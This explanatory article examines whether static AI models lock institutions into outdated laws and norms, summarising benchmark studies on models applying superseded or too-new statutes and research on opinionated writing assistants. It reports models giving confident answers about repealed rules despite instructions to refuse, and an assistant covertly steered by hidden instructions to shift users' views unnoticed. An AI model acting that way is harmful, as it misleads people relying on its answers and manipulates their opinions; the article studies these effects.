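# Institutional lock-in from widely deployed static AI models

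## What is fixed in a deployed AI model, and what lock-in means

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, read and produce text. Courts, government agencies and companies have begun to use them to summarise files, draft letters and recommend or make decisions. Most of these models stop learning when their training ends, but parliaments continue to amend statutes, courts overrule old judgments, and people revise their views of what is fair. The worry about institutional lock-in is that organisations that rely on such models would keep applying the rules, social norms and commercial preferences that prevailed when the models were trained, and would gradually lose the ability to do otherwise.

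That worry combines two claims, that the model does not change and that institutions therefore will not change either. The first is true in a narrower sense than it sounds, and the second also depends on several other assumptions.

### From training to release

The numbers inside a model are its weights, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The goal is to find weights θ that make −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) small, where x_t is the t-th piece of text. In a second stage, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the answers people prefer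 more likely. This stage strongly influences the model's manner and values, including what it refuses to do.

The developer stops adjusting the model once it is released. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, notes that both stages happen before deployment, and that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Such a model is called static or fixed. In an adaptive system, the weights or rules change, continuously or at short intervals, with data from the system's own use.

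A fixed model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January. The assistant has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. Most of the text in a training set is older than the cutoff, often by years.

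Developers have reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. According to Transformer, hostile users could easily talk a constantly updating model into racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates. Researchers noticed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it had learned before, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting.

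A third reason concerns paperwork, and it affects institutions most directly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning after release, identifies the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of such learning. While in use, a model accumulates test reports, security reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, those documents no longer describe the model in use. So the more carefully an agency vets a model, the more it has to redo when the model changes.

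### What an operator can still change

A benefits office might use a language model to assess claims for help with rent. The office is the operator, the organisation that puts the model to work, and it controls much of how the model is used. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every claim. It can give the model current documents to read alongside the claim, such as this year's table of savings limits. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The office can also keep a memory, meaning notes from earlier cases that the software feeds into later ones, and connect the model to tools such as a calculator or the population register.

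It can also choose the version. New versions arrive quickly. Since the summer of 2026, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has covered Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, each a separate fixed model. The product called Claude therefore changes every few months, while the model inside a particular office's system may stay the same for as long as the office keeps that version and the developer still offers it.

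*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience (an agent being a model that software allows to act over many steps), has a compact notation for this division. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever the surrounding software retains outside them, and e for new experience. A learner in general may update both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

With the weights frozen, the same rule shrinks to

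Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and everything the system gains from experience has to sit in s, as notes, saved procedures or revised instructions.

A model can improve considerably while its weights stay fixed. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a forecasting model that improved through changes to its written instructions alone. It started out level with a simple method that repeats last season's figures and ended as the strongest single method in the comparison. When the pattern in the data broke, another round of revisions corrected the forecasts. The paper reports only one such cycle, on one family of benchmarks, though it envisages a new round every quarter for a few dollars. Such changes are also easy to reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document that retrieval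 brings in, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

The benefits office can give the model a new savings limit in one line of text, but it can't as easily change how the model judges whether an excuse for a late form is reasonable. No document states that standard in full, and the model's version of it comes from thousands of texts that shaped its weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, bases a training method on a similar division. It treats the weights as the slow part of the system, which holds general habits of reasoning, and the supplied context as the fast part, which absorbs the details of a task. An institution can replace the context in an afternoon, but it mostly depends on the developer to change the weights.

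### How far deployed models learn from use

As of late 2026, deployed language models learn from use noticeably more than they did in the summer, but this learning takes place outside their weights. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) reviews systems in which language models configure computing networks, and all of those models keep their weights fixed once deployed. The paper also cites a taxonomy of six systems, none of which updates its weights from the results of its own actions. Network management is a technical niche, but general office products work in a similar way. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Claude Cowork and Codex, two widely used agents, as relying on predefined routines for storing memories and skills.

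The exam has 120 tasks. Each consists of five assignments from one job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. Later assignments draw on information and methods from earlier ones. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, but the agent keeps its notes from one assignment to the next. The best of 17 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. When the testers gave feedback after a failure and allowed one revision, the median gain was 5.3 percentage points.

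Neither figure measures learning alone. Assignments have about 27 criteria on average, and the agent fails if it misses any of them, so a low score may reflect difficulty more than poor memory. Some of the 5.3 points may also come from having a second try.

Epoch AI's benchmark tests more directly whether models improve with practice. Models play an obscure card-based board game, Earthborne Rangers, ten times, and only the last two games count. Once the running record grows too long, they can keep specific information only in notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, found no improvement even over 30 games. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but they did so from the first game, so progress came from replacing models and hardly at all from experience.

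That result did not last long. Epoch AI measures learning as a model's score with ten games minus its score with two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives out of 21 in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes three even newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten games.

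It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a benefits office, where there is no game score and a wrongly refused claimant who never appeals leaves nothing in the record for a model to take notes on. Practitioners still complain that deployed systems don't learn. Gradient Flow's newsletter piece *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes staff who patch the instructions and close the ticket, only for the same class of mistake to come back. The system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive.

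In narrower fields, it is practical to keep updating a model's weights as conditions change. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used maintenance data from the manufacturer Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. Prediction models that kept learning as new configurations entered production, with safeguards against forgetting the old ones, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Such updating is easier in a factory, which finds out fairly soon whether a machine has failed.

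### Lock-in and its neighbours

Lock-in is a state in which a rule, value or dominant position persists because the means of changing it have become weak or very hard to use. Long stability alone is not lock-in, since many rules last for centuries because people continue to want them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which argues that language models can entrench their users' beliefs, defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Its mathematical model uses a stricter definition, the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. That may be the right test for beliefs, but it is too strict for institutions, because an agency can reverse nearly anything if it is willing to commit enough money and effort. For institutions, the interesting question is how much money and effort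 a reversal would take.

Three more ordinary conditions look like lock-in from outside, and the benefits office can supply an example of each.

Staleness is error caused by applying facts or rules that were correct at the training cutoff but no longer are. For example, a model might refuse a benefit claim in May because it applies the savings limit from before an April increase. The error stops once a clerk adds the new limit to the model's instructions.

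Inertia is just slowness to change. The office still uses a claim form that everybody dislikes because nobody has found time to redesign it, but the manager could replace it next month at little cost.

Path dependence means that present options depend on earlier choices, even accidental ones. The office's first database had room for only one record per address, so staff came to treat everyone at an address as one household, and each later system copied the arrangement. This history explains the arrangement but doesn't show whether the office could still change it, which might take only a modest budget.

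Now suppose the legislature redefines a household, but the office keeps using the old definition. The model tends to apply it even when instructed otherwise, the assessors who could work through a claim by hand have retired, and appeals go to a second copy of the same model. This is lock-in, because the law has changed but claimants see no difference. Staleness, inertia and path dependence may all have contributed.

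Lock-in varies in duration, scope and difficulty of reversal. It can last a few years until a contract ends, a generation, or, in some writing about the far future, millions of years. Its scope can range from a single office to every agency in a country, and it widens with monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same model or very similar ones. Buying a different model is much easier than retraining a profession that has forgotten how to do the work.

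Lock-in is sometimes good. Constitutions deliberately make some rights hard to repeal. Similarly, a model that kept giving every claimant written reasons after a hostile minister had told offices to stop would protect people. But fixed weights preserve whatever rules they contain, and nobody decided beforehand which ones were worth keeping.

### Four conditions

There is no established theory of when a fixed model would lock an institution in. The four conditions below are one way to organize the question, and lock-in requires all of them.

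1. The model's content is fixed in the respect that matters. Frozen weights alone do not settle this. If the disputed point is a number or the text of a statute, retrieval can supply the new one, and what remains to be tested is whether the model follows it. If the point is a habit of judgement, fixed weights come much closer to fixed content.

2. The model's output decides outcomes. A model that drafts letters for an assessor who reads each file has influence, but the assessor still decides. The condition holds when the output takes effect by itself, or when the person who signs it off almost never departs from it.

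3. The institution is slow to replace the model. What counts is the service life, the time from a model's deployment in an institution to its replacement there. An office that moves to a new version twice a year carries old content for months at most, unless the new version has inherited the same content from similar training data.

4. The people or procedures that would correct the model have weakened. Appeals, audits, elections and experienced staff can all overrule a model that is outdated, decisive and long in service. While they work, the institution has a run of errors to fix. Once they stop working, the old rule has nothing left to dislodge it.

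A list like this can make it seem too likely or too unlikely that all four conditions hold together. If each had a 70% chance of holding and the four were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). If the same causes produced all four, it could be as high as 70%. In a real office, the conditions are hardly independent. Once the model settles most claims, assessors get less practice, and an office with few practised assessors finds it harder to notice that the model needs replacing and to keep the service running while it is replaced.

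## How a fixed model handles rules that change after its training

A model's outdated knowledge is easiest to observe with statutes, because an amending act sets the date a new rule replaces the old one, while social norms shift without such a date. If the model's training data end before that date and a question concerns later events, there is usually one right answer, based on the new rule, and one predictable wrong answer, based on the old one.

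Statutes change often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the statute book of 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of them, the court cited at least one provision that has since changed or disappeared. Of the 1,031 acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amend or repeal earlier ones. The effect is smaller over a couple of years. An earlier benchmark by the same team used the 2024 text of Thai civil and commercial law, and about 2.3% of its citations were out of date by 2026. If an office kept a model for two years, most of the law in it would therefore still be right, but a small, growing part would be wrong, and nothing would mark which part.

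### An email to a landlord

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents a test of 312 questions about German statutes in which the answer depends on the version of the law. In one, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another flat and objects by email on 20 February on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand.

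The tenant is right because section 574b of the German Civil Code changed within the previous eight weeks. Until the end of 2024, it required an objection in writing, which in German law means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, it has required only "text form", a legible declaration that names its sender, so an email qualifies.

A fixed model can answer from its weights alone, it can search the web, or the software around it can supply the version of section 574b that was valid on 20 February 2025. The German test compares all three methods, with two variants of the last.

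Its 312 questions come in three sets. The first, which includes the tenancy case, has 115 questions that depend on amendments after 1 November 2024, later than the training cutoff of the two models tested. Another 113 describe older events, to which a superseded version of the law applies. The remaining 84 also concern older events but require several provisions at once. A language model drafted 697 questions from pairs of statute versions, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. A second language model marked the answers, and on a sample of 48 questions its marks correlated closely with a legal expert's (0.853).

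The figures below are the percentages of answers whose legal outcome was fully correct.

| Questions | Model | Memory only | Web search | Dated retrieval, by table of contents | Dated retrieval, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| After the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| Older law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
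| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 57.1 |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 39.3 |

### Answering from memory

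ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the post-cutoff questions right from memory. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that applies the old rule would be expected to score below chance, because the questions are built so that the old rule gives the wrong result. Neither model gave any answer on this set with fully correct legal reasoning.

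The models also gave little warning. They were told to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient. In the memory-only setting they had no texts, so the instructions, taken literally, required them to refuse every time. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to answer 22 of the 115 questions, so the tenant's adviser would mostly have received a confident explanation of a rule that no longer existed.

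All five models are old by now, but a newer one would have the same problem with rules that changed after its own training. Models can also misremember which version applied when, even if the law was in their training data. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 60.6%. When the question named a particular version and asked whether it was in force on that date, the same model was right 92.9% of the time, provided it could reason before answering. Recognising the right version is evidently much easier than recalling it, which is a reason to give the model the versions.

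### Searching the web

Web search helped unevenly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 24.3% to 63.5% on the post-cutoff questions, while ChatGPT-5.1 gained only seven points and applied the right version of the rule without error in 16.5% of its answers. Both models chose whether to search and what to search for. That may be part of the problem, because nothing in particular prompts a model to search for a newer rule when its weights already contain a complete and plausible one.

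On questions about older law, web search tended to return the current text instead of the version then in force. Prior and colleagues split these questions by whether the events came before or after October 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the later events. ChatGPT-5.2 scored slightly lower with web search than without it.

Training can make AI search agents include dates in their queries more often. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted the queries with explicit dates that such agents produced for Chinese legal questions. Existing agents produced between 97 and 227. An agent that the team built on the same small model and trained on questions from 13 amendment periods produced more than 500 on each of two test sets. But this training changed the model's weights, which an ordinary operator cannot do.

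### Supplying the version in force

In version-filtered retrieval, a program chooses the text by date before the model reads anything. In the German test it works as follows:

1. A simple pattern-matching rule picks the date of the events out of the question, here February 2025.
2. The program discards every version of every provision that was not valid on that date. The signature requirement of section 574b disappears at this point.
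3. The model names the statute that governs the question, here the Civil Code.
4. The program finds the relevant sections, either by comparing the wording of the question with the wording of the statute or by letting the model choose from the table of contents.
5. The model receives the full text of those sections and answers.

Both models then got at least 83% of the post-cutoff outcomes right. The old rule was still in their weights, but they mostly followed the text they were given. The two ways of finding sections did about equally well. Removing the date filter substantially lowered accuracy on the questions Prior and colleagues used for that check. The models' reasoning was weaker than their outcomes and was fully correct in only 46% to 51% of the answers. The test is also easier than practice, since each question states its date and the program is told which of six statutes it may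 need.

The Thai benchmark measures how the version of the law affects a model's answers, separately from how well the model finds the relevant sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models exactly the sections that a court had relied on, first in the version in force on the day of the decision and then in today's version. A panel of three language models marked the answers on the Thai bar examination's scale of 0 to 10. Scores were 0.25 points lower with today's version where parliament had amended a section, and 0.79 points lower where the section no longer existed. Where the text had not changed, the scores differed by 0.01 points.

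The average for amended sections combines two very different groups. In 331 cases the amendment changed only the wording, as when a rule on dividing property after divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse", and there was no loss. In 428 cases the amendment changed the rule itself, and the loss was 0.45 points. Changing a few words can be enough to change the rule. An amendment to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with one to section 115, which removed the protection that buyers acting in good faith had under section 114.

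Stronger models generally lost more when given the wrong version, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, presumably because they make better use of any text they receive, even one that does not apply. When models had to search for the sections themselves, using an index of the law in force at the relevant time recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, less than the full loss. Searches of that index found the right sections only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for an index of current law, so much of the remaining gain would come from better search.

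### A bias towards newer law

With Chinese court records, a fixed model typically errs by applying law that is too new, unlike in the earlier cases, where it appeared to rely on outdated law.

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. Laws generally do not apply to events that came before them, so courts went on using the old statutes for older disputes, such as a case decided in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the Code. In their benchmark, TALD-Bench, a model is given the facts and the plaintiff's claims and must name the provisions that apply. The score is the number of provisions for which the model and the court chose the same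 version, divided by the number that either chose.

Nine models were tested four times on samples of 100 cases under the new law and 100 under the old. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.820 and 0.014, and GPT-5.4, which had the smallest gap, scored 0.701 and 0.237. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. The gap is smaller in newer models but remains, with a best old-law score of 0.410 among the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models.

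Missing knowledge explains little of this, because the models had most of what they needed and did not use it by default. Shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about when the Code applies, though there were only 16 of these, with two options each. A reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively, with no rule for choosing, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.135 to 0.474 on old-law cases and GPT-5.4 from 0.237 to 0.416, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.113.

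Suppose rule A governed a type of contract until the end of 2020, rule B replaced it in 2021, and parliament replaces B with rule C in 2027. A model whose training data end in 2025 will tend to apply B, the latest law in those data, to contracts from all three periods. B is too new for a contract from 2016, right for one from 2023 and too old for one from 2028. Fan and colleagues found a matching pattern when they asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years. The models were most accurate on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and less accurate on earlier and later ones.

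It is less clear how general the preference is. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for it mixed, because the models did significantly better on recent events than on older ones only when they used the web. They also cite medical tests by Vladika and colleagues in which models often gave outdated verdicts because older literature dominated the training data. If parliament amends a statute a month before the cutoff, a similar problem probably arises, because nearly everything written about the statute describes the old rule. By contrast, commentators had several years to write about China's Civil Code. The effective cutoff for a given rule may therefore be well before the official one.

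A model with this bias toward newer law does not favor old rules over reforms that were well established when its training ended. If anything, it applies those reforms too broadly, to the disadvantage of people who arranged their affairs under the earlier law. It contributes to lock-in only when the next reform comes, and the office can then supply the new text. The bias may even make the model more likely to follow that text. In the German test, dated retrieval worked better with law newer than the training data (83% to 87% correct outcomes) than with superseded law (39% to 81%), though different models took the two kinds of question.

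### Keeping the outside text current

All of this works only if somebody maintains a statute book with every version and the right dates. Germany has no official one, and the German test used a privately run website. German amendments appear in the official gazette as editing instructions, for example to replace "3,000" with "5,000", and someone must then merge them into the statute. The official website can be slow to do this. An act on data protection in telecommunications took effect on 14 May 2024, and the site had not incorporated it by 30 July 2025.

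*Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 908 tasks that involved merging amendments into the text of four German codes. The model produced exactly the correct text in 50.3% of them. In 117 chains of successive amendments, averaging 2.79 steps, it did so in only 20.5%, since a mistake at one step can leave the next amendment without the text it refers to. Standard similarity scores were mostly above 90% and so gave little indication of these errors. A legal expert who read 100 of the inexact versions judged that 36 materially changed the content of the section and another 12 made a change that was major or critical to someone's rights. Most of the errors were easy to fix once noticed.

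These figures come from a small 2025 model, and faulty text extraction from PDFs caused some of the errors, especially in the Income Tax Act. Current models would very likely do better, and the task may not need a language model at all. The same paper describes a Japanese system from 2008 that reached 99.47% accuracy by applying sixteen fixed text patterns to well-structured files. If a parliament published its amendments in that form, much of the difficulty would disappear.

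People also make mistakes when they rely on outdated legal texts. In October 2019 a higher administrative court in south-west Germany banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches in SC Freiburg's new football stadium. It relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017 with limits five decibels higher.

A second model that checks the first one's citations may miss outdated ones if the record of changes is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested such checkers on technical standards for the internet, which replace one another much as statutes do. Each checker saw the titles, dates and summaries of an old document and its successor. With an accurate list of replacements, the four checkers caught all or nearly all of 48 outdated citations. The team then deleted half of the list. Of the 24 citations affected, Gemini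 3.1 Pro caught 23 with no list at all but only one with the incomplete list. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning the checkers that the list was incomplete restored most of the catches but also produced false alarms about documents that were still valid. A legal database is a different setting, but if an agency forgot to enter an amendment, a checker could easily miss outdated citations in the same way.

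Case law makes upkeep harder, because an overruling often provides no replacement text. The court just states, somewhere in a long opinion, that an earlier decision no longer binds. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court expressly overruled itself. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion (median length about 17,600 words) and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time, GPT-5 71%, and the other three between 1% and 33%. GPT-5 was correct for 82% of opinions since 1954 but 35% of those before 1882, of which there were only 17.

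When asked whether one named case had overruled another, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time and mostly answered that it didn't know. The models date from 2025, so these percentages probably understate what current models can do. The test measured reading rather than memory, so retrieval alone would not have prevented the errors. A list of overruled decisions would have prevented them, and the researchers took their cases from such a list, which exists for the Supreme Court.

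### Which changes can come from outside

Whether an operator can bring a fixed model up to date depends largely on the kind of change. New amounts, deadlines and formal requirements are the easiest to handle. The tenant's email is typical, because one sentence can state the whole reform and decide the case. Repeals are nearly as easy, but a database of current law contains no trace of a repealed rule. Unless the database includes an entry with the rule's end date, the model may apply the old rule it learned in training.

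Transitional questions are harder, because a date filter works only if the relevant date has been identified. If two firms signed a contract before the Civil Code took effect and are still performing it, the applicable law can depend on whether their dispute concerns the signing or the performance. Chinese law also applies some new provisions to earlier events, to fill a gap or to protect someone's rights better. In criminal cases, German courts compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the more lenient, so a filter that returned only one version would omit half of what the court needs. As Huang and colleagues argue, filtering by date cannot settle such questions on its own, but it can still help a lot once someone has settled them. For example, in an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the search agent that Fan and colleagues trained received the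 old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. Other systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

Giving a fixed model updated text helps least when a rule's application changes but its wording doesn't, or when the rule is an open standard, such as the benefits office's "reasonable excuse" for a late form. In both cases there is little new text to supply. Even when models could search the law in force, the best of 33 on the Thai benchmark scored 7.78 out of 10, so they are also limited in how well they apply the law to the facts.

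A model with fixed weights can still apply an ordinary statutory amendment if it is given the current text. An office that maintains a statute book with dated entries and supplies the relevant sections can expect the model to follow a reform in most cases, though about one in six outcomes in the German tests was still wrong. If the office stops updating the statute book, the model will revert to the rule in force at its training cutoff, and the office's letters will be worded as confidently as before.

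## How social norms fixed in training reach the people who use a model

Social norms, unlike statutes, change without an official text. When English speakers began to call an unknown doctor "they" instead of "he", an office that wanted its model to do the same would have had no official document to give it. Two papers from 2021 argued that language models would keep norms like these from changing.

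Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe how social movements use language to challenge the dominant account of events, producing new words and norms. Software built on an older model would keep repeating the earlier, less inclusive account, an effect the paper calls "value-lock". Its main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people sooner and more fully, and they wrote and updated articles about past cases. A model trained before then would have learned from less complete coverage. A movement's ideas might never reach the training data if the press ignored it.

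Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them researchers at the AI company DeepMind, surveyed the risks of language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They imagined a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. They also pointed to the word "queer", a former slur that many people now use for themselves. They argued that a model that kept to the older usage could make such changes harder, and might even impede movements that use language to shift power.

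Both papers relied on examples and earlier research, and neither measured whether a model had slowed a change in norms. Their claim assumes that a model expresses the norms of its training data, that its users pick up those norms, and that society would otherwise have moved on from them.

### From the training text to the finished model

To predict text well in pretraining, a model has to learn what writers take for granted. If most sentences about a surgeon continue with "he", training makes "he" more probable. The software that turns probabilities into words can exaggerate the pattern. Weidinger and colleagues note that programs often output only the most probable word, so a form used in 60% of cases in the data could appear in 100% of the output. Chat products usually select words partly at random, which weakens this effect.

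The text a model is trained on isn't a fair sample of what people thought at the time. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another widely used collection left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most were sexual terms, and the filter probably also removed many pages by gay and transgender writers. The norms in a model's weights may therefore have differed from society's even when training ended.

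Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, accepts that a model straight out of pretraining mirrors the values in its data, but argues that a finished product need not. Developers can use later training on people's ratings to steer it towards values more or less of their choosing. Constitutional AI is a variant in which they list the desired norms in a "constitution" and train the model to follow it. Bowman also cites evidence that including more examples of unwanted behaviour in pretraining can make it easier to teach a model to avoid that behaviour, but warns that all these methods can fail in subtle ways.

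Later training can change a model's opinions substantially. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked small models' stances on different topics during this stage. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the frequency of a given stance changed by as much as 40 percentage points on elections and politics and by 25 on family and relationships.

### How values differ between versions

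Successive versions of a model learn from much of the same text, but only some closely resemble each other, which suggests that the text alone does not settle a model's values. *Value Portrait* (2025), which scores models on the kinds of value that psychologists measure in people, found only small differences between three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scores for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), benevolence, self-direction and achievement fell slightly. But the variant that OpenAI had tuned for its chat product scored 0.06 on universalism, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the others, and two versions of Mistral Small, a French model, differed sharply.

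Political behaviour varies more. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on whether they treat paired requests from opposite political sides with the same warmth and helpfulness. OpenAI's scores rose from 40.8% with GPT-4 to 64.7% with GPT-5, fell to 43.0% with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 57.2% with GPT-5.5. The scores for xAI's Grok rose from 54.4% (Grok 3) to 67.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast), then fell to 48.4% (Grok 4.3). Only the Claude Opus models improved fairly steadily, from 36.5% to 51.8%.

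Other audits found changes in political stance. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), an update moved OpenAI's main model from a liberal lean towards neutrality, though the three AI judges that classified the answers agreed with one another only modestly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July on the same conversations. The newer model no longer accommodated liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones.

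Sometimes the model changes without the customer noticing, because the provider can point the same model name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

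These results go against part of the 2021 argument. Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language. Companies now release new versions every few months, and the values the models express do change, but it is much less clear that they change in step with society. The political scores go up and down with no common direction, which looks more like a by-product of each company's training decisions than a response to public opinion.

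*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one item in each of 96 categories, such as a language or a dance, and measured how unusual each answer was in bits, where one bit corresponds to an answer that comes up half the time. Newer releases within six large model families tended to give more conventional answers, a trend that runs across companies. In the categories where models agreed most, the oldest member of each family averaged 1.04 bits and the newest 0.48. The correlation with release order is weak (−0.27), and DeepSeek's v3.2 was a strong exception. Still, replacing an old model with a new one apparently doesn't bring back much variety.

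### Writing with a model that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether a model's opinions influence those of its users. In the study, 1,506 Americans answered a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, running on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions one word at a time. Hidden instructions told the assistant to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491 people). The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to shift towards the writer's own view.

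Independent judges then labelled each sentence. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help.

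The participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for what people wrote. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

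*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study by a team that again included Mor Naaman of Cornell University, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The questions were more divisive, covering topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who had accepted none of its suggestions. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference.

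One explanation comes from *Reactive Writers*, an interview and observation study of people writing with an opinionated assistant. It found that they stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones the assistant suggests.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) calls this "reactive writing". It would explain the shift in people who rejected every suggestion, because they still spent their time considering the assistant's arguments.

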